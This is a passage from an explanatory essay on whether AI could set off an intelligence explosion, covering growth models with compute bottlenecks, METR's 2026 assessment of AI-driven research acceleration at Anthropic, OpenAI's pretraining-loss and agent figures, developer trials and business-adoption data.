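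In the worked example with β = 0.2 and one doubling per round, suppose no round can take less than two months. The first four doublings still take 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. The fifth would have taken slightly less than two months, so from then on *A* doubles every two months, or 64-fold a year. Around month 25, when *A* would have become infinite without the minimum, it has reached about 256 times its starting level. The minimum delays a thousandfold improvement only slightly, from month 23 to month 29. With β = 0.5, it makes no difference for the first five years.

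Growth can be faster than exponential even with a minimum generation time, because later rounds can bring larger gains. Suppose every round lasts exactly two months and the AI that exists at the start of a round does all the research in it. With β = 0.2, *A* reaches about 43 times its starting level after two years and about 60,000 times after three, and the last round alone multiplies it by eight. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, the normal result of a feedback loop that takes time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but that wouldn't be a sign of an approaching singularity.

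In Ord's examples, a round of improvement could take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology, months for better pretraining (the long first phase of training), or seconds for better scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model act as an agent). The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI replaces slow human work, settle into a very fast exponential once rounds stop getting shorter, and level off as the software nears some limit.

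Eth and Davidson had a partial answer to the problem of training time. If algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut the length of a training run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If developers repeat this, training runs keep getting shorter. Ord agrees that this would work while it lasted, but expects training time to reach a minimum. Chan and colleagues say some current training runs last three months or more, and note that developers can also keep improving an existing model without starting again.

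Ord's correction rules out the most extreme curves and gives people something concrete to measure. But as he says, progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration then stopped, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Forethought's simulations

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covered more of the process than these equations do, including hardware research, rising spending on chips, and the period when AI can do only part of the work. It dates from before AI wrote most of the code at AI companies, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

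In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden narrow the question to what happens after AI can do all AI research, with the stock of chips fixed. They start from the same growth equation and add compute for experiments as an input alongside labour. They also assume a limit to how good software can get, and lower *r* by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Then they run the model many times, drawing its inputs at random from these ranges:

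| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. The figures for progress within four months are 41% and 12%. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress, so software alone has to advance by six years at its own recent pace to produce three years of overall progress.

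At the median values, there is hardly any explosion. *r* starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after which progress slows. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research and makes it eight times as fast.

How much progress jumps when AI takes over research depends on what "takes over" means. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In a simple calculation with λ = 0.6 and equal weights on labour and compute, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Estimates based on small surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements.

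They reach their value for *r*, 1.2, through a series of adjustments. They start with 1.4, from image recognition, and double it to 2.8 because a more efficient training method also allows more capable models. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments will no longer be growing. They cut it again to 1.7 because researchers won't have new scales of hardware to design algorithms for, and finally to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. They give a reason for each step, but most of the sizes are judgement calls. Without the doubling, the same adjustments would give about 0.6, and the typical run would slow down from the beginning.

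The distance to the limit is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficiently AI could learn than a human brain by adding up possible gains from better data, better learning rules and better coordination. They acknowledge that this involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

They also tested a version with retraining time, in which training has to get twice as fast whenever software progress does. The results barely changed, because this version lets developers keep shortening training runs as much as they need. A minimum training time would matter more. If each new generation took three months, only four would fit into a year, so making ten years of progress in that year would require each to be two and a half years ahead of the one before. Three years of progress would require nine months' worth per generation,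 which is much easier to believe.

### Fixed chips and experiments

AI research takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing number of researchers, human or AI, has to share them. How much this slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, thinking can largely replace experiments, but when it is below 1, research stalls unless both increase.

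The next table gives the amount of research for different values of σ if labour grows but compute for experiments doesn't. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

| Labour multiplied by | Research if σ = 0.5 | Research if σ = 1 | Research if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

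*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the threshold for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, λ is first multiplied by labour's weight, so with equal weights a λ of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3. In the worked example, β = 0.5 then gives a fizzle instead of an explosion, and β = 0.2 reaches its asymptote in 90 months instead of 25. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

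Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and research labor can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips were getting cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves. But the experiments that matter might be the ones close in size to a company's largest models, and those get more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment.

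The data are too limited to choose between these results, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two variables whose relationship they want to measure, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with 90% going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The baseline estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to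 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson think AI systems doing research could work around a shortage of chips. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. A large supply of careful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, pick more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early. It could also learn more from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

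Software improvements that let experiments use less compute don't help if the experiments have to match the frontier, since the same improvements raise the frontier. Learning from small trials is more promising, but by Whitfill and Wu's reasoning AI would have to keep getting better at it. If AI could learn from trials a thousandth of the size but never improved on that, the number of useful experiments would rise a thousandfold once, and then the bottleneck would return. Many ideas that look good at small scale also fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5.

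Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, the source of Paino's remark, also describes a problem with the compute used for training itself. Some innovations save more compute the larger the model. In one set of experiments, researchers compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of large models, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

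If this is right, much of what people have counted as software progress came from applying a few old ideas at larger scale. Crediting all of it to researchers would then make estimates of *r* too high, and much of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure for large models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and AI might be able to keep improving data without more chips.

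The newsletter also makes a correction that would raise *r*. It estimates that software has been getting about ten times as efficient each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, whereas many estimates of *r* assumed three times. For the same growth in research effort, the faster rate would roughly double *r*. Weighing both corrections, the writer now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before but still possible, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

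Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair. How easily thinking can substitute for experiments, and vice versa, affects the result more than any plausible change in λ or β, and nobody has a usable measurement of it.

### Work that AI can't do yet

The equations so far assume that AI can already do all the research. Until it can, the tasks that still need people can hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a large set of interdependent tasks. Better technology has two separate effects in this model. It gets more research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stopped shrinking, the number of people would cap research however cheap AI labour became, just as a fixed stock of chips does when σ is below 1.

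Automating one part of the work can still cause a burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two steps that each use half the compute. If AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency at most doubles, and then the other step uses nearly all the compute. Progress speeds up, then stalls until AI can improve the second step too. A few months of acceleration could therefore be the start of an explosion or one of these temporary spurts.

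The model also separates the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader ones that make it useful in the economy. The feedback loop runs only through the narrower abilities. AI might become superhuman at writing efficient code, which a computer can check, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or hard-to-verify judgements. An intelligence explosion in this model can therefore leave economic growth almost unchanged.

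Ord makes a similar point about *A*, which usually stands for efficiency in these models. Rapid growth in *A* therefore means many more AI researchers of a given quality, but not necessarily cleverer ones. Some tasks might be impossible with current methods even with unlimited compute. But AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more useful, so a model of efficiency alone may understate what they could achieve.

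### How one parameter can reverse the answer

Cunningham and colleagues go on to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration requires a product above one:

- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise with compute.
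- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the number they know least about.

Each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of their own productivity to estimate that the actual figure is around 9% and rising, so by their estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough.

Changing one input reverses the conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough at 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues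 left this out because they don't know how much companies spend on running AI for research compared with staff and experiments.

Even an accurate figure for today's returns would not settle whether an explosion will happen. That depends on whether returns stay high enough as software improves, which Ord points out no measurement over a limited range can establish. Returns could be well above one now and fall soon afterwards, or be slightly below one and rise as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Better data would still reduce the uncertainty considerably. The most useful figures would be how AI companies divide their research spending, how quickly their algorithms are actually improving, and how much of that improvement their AI systems produce. Most of these figures exist only inside the companies.

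## Measurements inside AI companies

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let outsiders see some of these figures. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

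### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. The team never asked to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but it did learn when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

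Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

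That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

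METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's conclusion of about two also rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

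METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is hard to know which way such pressures would push the estimate, since a finding of rapid acceleration is awkward for a company's safety commitments but attractive to its investors.

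### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

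According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore mostly measuring people doing research faster with AI's help, a much weaker feedback loop than the full automation in the growth models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index may have sped up because the company benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and that AI assistance with research had little to do with it. In 2024 OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering, and its scores started rising about twice as fast. Anthropic's public models showed no such change then, but their scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI assistance had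 sped up the whole field on top of reasoning training, we would expect the leading scores to have accelerated twice, to about four times the original pace, but each company's scores accelerated only once.

This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 with other developers included, because the baseline then already includes OpenAI's faster period. METR agrees that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It disagrees about why Anthropic's progress was still fast a year later, and Anthropic redacted its reasons. Nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out on the public evidence alone.

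Another possibility is that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger and more capable class of model, and the data from public models alone could be read this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well, though that is still a substantial acceleration.

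The acceleration could still matter even if AI didn't cause it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI supplied little extra labour but progress sped up anyway, each unit of research effort must have produced more than Davidson expected. That too would make an intelligence explosion more likely, unless Anthropic also greatly increased some other input, such as hiring or compute for experiments. At least one of METR's interviewees thought hiring was the main cause of the acceleration.

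### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

The number two has a special meaning at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions:

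- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey on automated research provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

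In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), it also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

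METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

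The answer depends partly on how one reads the conditions. By METR's central figures, the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old pace, which is above METR's central estimate but within its interval. However, Cotra's conditions don't clearly require AI alone to double the pace, since they require only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

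The ratio also depends on the baseline, and a faster baseline would lower it. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR compares with a nineteen-month period that may have been unusually slow. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public data are too imprecise to show whether the true figure is just above or just below two.

### Why twelve times faster can mean twice as fast

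In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that their best internal model sped up their work about twelve times on average. In the second quarter of 2026, they were producing eight times as much code per person as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Both figures are compatible with the company improving its models only twice as fast.

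Suppose a research project takes 12 working days of thinking, coding and analysis and 8 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first part twelve times as fast, the project takes 9 days instead of 20, so it moves 2.2 times as fast. Suppose also that research supplies half of the company's progress, and growth in training compute, which continues at its old pace, supplies the other half. Overall progress then runs at 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.2, or about 1.6 times the old rate.

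| Speed of thinking, coding and analysis | Length of project | Speed of project | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 20 days | 1 times | 1 times |
| 3 times | 12 days | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 9 days | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Instantaneous | 8 days | 2.5 times | 1.75 times |

In this example, no amount of AI help can double overall progress. The example assumes that every project needs the same 8 days of experiments, but in real research, extra thinking can replace some of them.

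Cotra allows for such substitution and works backwards from the doubling. If growth in training compute hasn't changed, she reasons, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because of uncertainty, including about AI's share. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to perhaps 10 by now. She stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

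Cotra's 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but they are different quantities. Hers would require employees to do everything ten times faster, including reading, talking and deciding what to try, while someone who clicks on "12×" in a poll may be thinking mainly of writing code. In April 2026, when some people took Anthropic to be reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same demanding standard. To meet it, the company would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who could each work four hours in every hour. The post called it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this.

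People also change what they work on. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work to their team or managers. A chart that would take two hours by hand may take five minutes with AI, but the team has not gained two hours if nobody would have made the chart by hand.

Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up counts against only the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. A shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace, and Anthropic hasn't come close enough to that pace for anyone to know. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, though without much confidence, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

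### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures what its agents can finish without help. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference (running finished models). The heaviest users among the researchers ran up $23,000 a day in AI costs.

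Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but at 46% people still need to be closely involved. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the next, agents will complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. At a 79% success rate, they would do so 31% of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and as they come to trust agents with harder work, the success rate may understate the improvement.

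OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post of 6 September with the same main title, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the measures of individual work, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

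In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser meaning than full automation.

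The article also links this help from AI to a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the company may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. AI would then produce much of the gains without speeding up progress. A remark in an interview is therefore much weaker evidence about pace than METR's examination of Anthropic's data.

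### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before developers teach a language model to answer questions or write software, they pretrain it to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity converts the loss into a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

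In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, measured on a sample of its own code held out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in less than six months as it did in the more than three years before February 2026. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

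AI-assisted research is one possible explanation for the bend in the line, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary one. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around the time of the bend, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ideas that people had already come up with, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had.

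If gw is right, the old rate is a poor baseline because it comes partly from a period when something was going wrong, and the new rate won't last once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the new rate instead comes from AI's help, that help should increase over the next few models as the AI improves.

Broader measures of what OpenAI's models can do also do not show the break in the trend. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesise that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. Loss tests one prediction at a time, but on a benchmark a model can often write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.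 A model could therefore get much better at single predictions while gaining less from a long answer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in the article, mainly to discuss whether companies could use loss to set limits on AI development. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast.

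### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can show how AI affects someone's work more directly than company data can, because access to AI is assigned at random. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result surprised many people at the time, but the tools tested are now far out of date.

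METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

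METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI, which the trial needed for comparison. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

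METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants started several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" and says the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

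METR is considering several replacements. It could run short, intensive experiments at higher pay or give everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from holding back individual tasks but probably drive away even more of the developers who rely on AI. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how fast people write software, which is one part of AI research.

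### Lambert's friction and Naam's missing explosion

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects AI to become central to building AI without setting off a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to make the next one bigger, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three. The more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more of the work is redundant or wasted, so he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

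Lambert's most specific reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's loss or raise one score. But a model with a better score isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers also make many ideas work together without letting a gain in one area damage another. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

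Lambert wrote this in March, before METR's assessment. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is faster than his straight line would suggest, but METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, where he already expected AI to do well. OpenAI's figures, with 79% success at checking training runs and 25% at complex inference coding, fit his picture of uneven ability. His argument from friction is weaker. He shows convincingly that there are losses, but he doesn't measure them, and a loop can lose a lot at each step and still speed up. Suppose each improvement would lead to another 1.8 times as large without friction. If a third is lost to friction, the next improvement is still 1.2 times as large. If half is lost, it is only 0.9 times as large, and progress fades.

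The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that keeping up today's pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. In September he also saw no sign of acceleration in the data. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

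METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later and weakens the claim about missing acceleration, at least for one company. It is less direct evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself, because a single rise to twice the old pace could come from a loop that is still too weak to keep accelerating. But the size of the shortfall he describes is very uncertain. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop fell short by a factor of less than two, and a higher estimate of algorithmic progress closed the gap.

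Davidson regards METR's findings as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but thinks it's still uncertain whether one will happen. He adds that even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating AI progress, fully automating the research would make progress much faster than it is now. In his simulations with Houlden, most of the speed in a typical run came from this initial jump.

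## Evidence from business, science and the physical world

AI research at Anthropic may be running at about twice its old pace, but a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense also requires the rest of the economy to speed up. By late 2026 that had hardly begun. Many businesses used AI, but few reported much effect, and economic growth was still within its usual range.

### Many users, small effects

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. The share saying yes has reached 25.0%, according to a Goldman Sachs tracker cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to be using AI six months from now. In computing and publishing, the share is already above 60%.

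The longer trend is harder to read because the survey question has changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives 3.7% for September 2023 and about 10% for late 2025, both from when the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The figure rose to about 18% almost at once when the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, so the newest answers may not be quite comparable either.

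Far fewer people use AI heavily. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it at work every day in the third quarter of 2026 (Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study that Gallup took part in found that 28% used it at least weekly (Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

Figures on working hours are the most useful for estimating generative AI's economic effect. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all working hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. An hour of use therefore saves about 21 minutes. If people used all of the saved time to produce more, output would be roughly 2.2% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.6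 percentage points of growth a year. The actual contribution is probably smaller, since people don't spend every saved minute on more work.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found even smaller effects. Of their firms, 69% used AI, far more than in the Census figure, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, whereas growth of 19% a year would raise it by 69%. The executives may have been too cautious, since the survey dates from early 2026, before the year's strongest models came out, but their forecast would have to be too low by a factor of more than eighty for AI to produce that much growth.

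A few AI-heavy American industries are exceptions. Their output per worker is rising quickly while their payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). But in last winter's Census survey, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

AI's clearest effect on the physical economy so far comes from building the machines that AI runs on. Goldman expects companies worldwide to invest over $1 trillion in AI during 2026. In the United States, yearly investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Lichtenberg concludes that AI looks, for now, more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. This spending fits Christiano's premise about heavy early investment, but there is less support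 for his premise that slightly worse AI would already have a large effect on growth.

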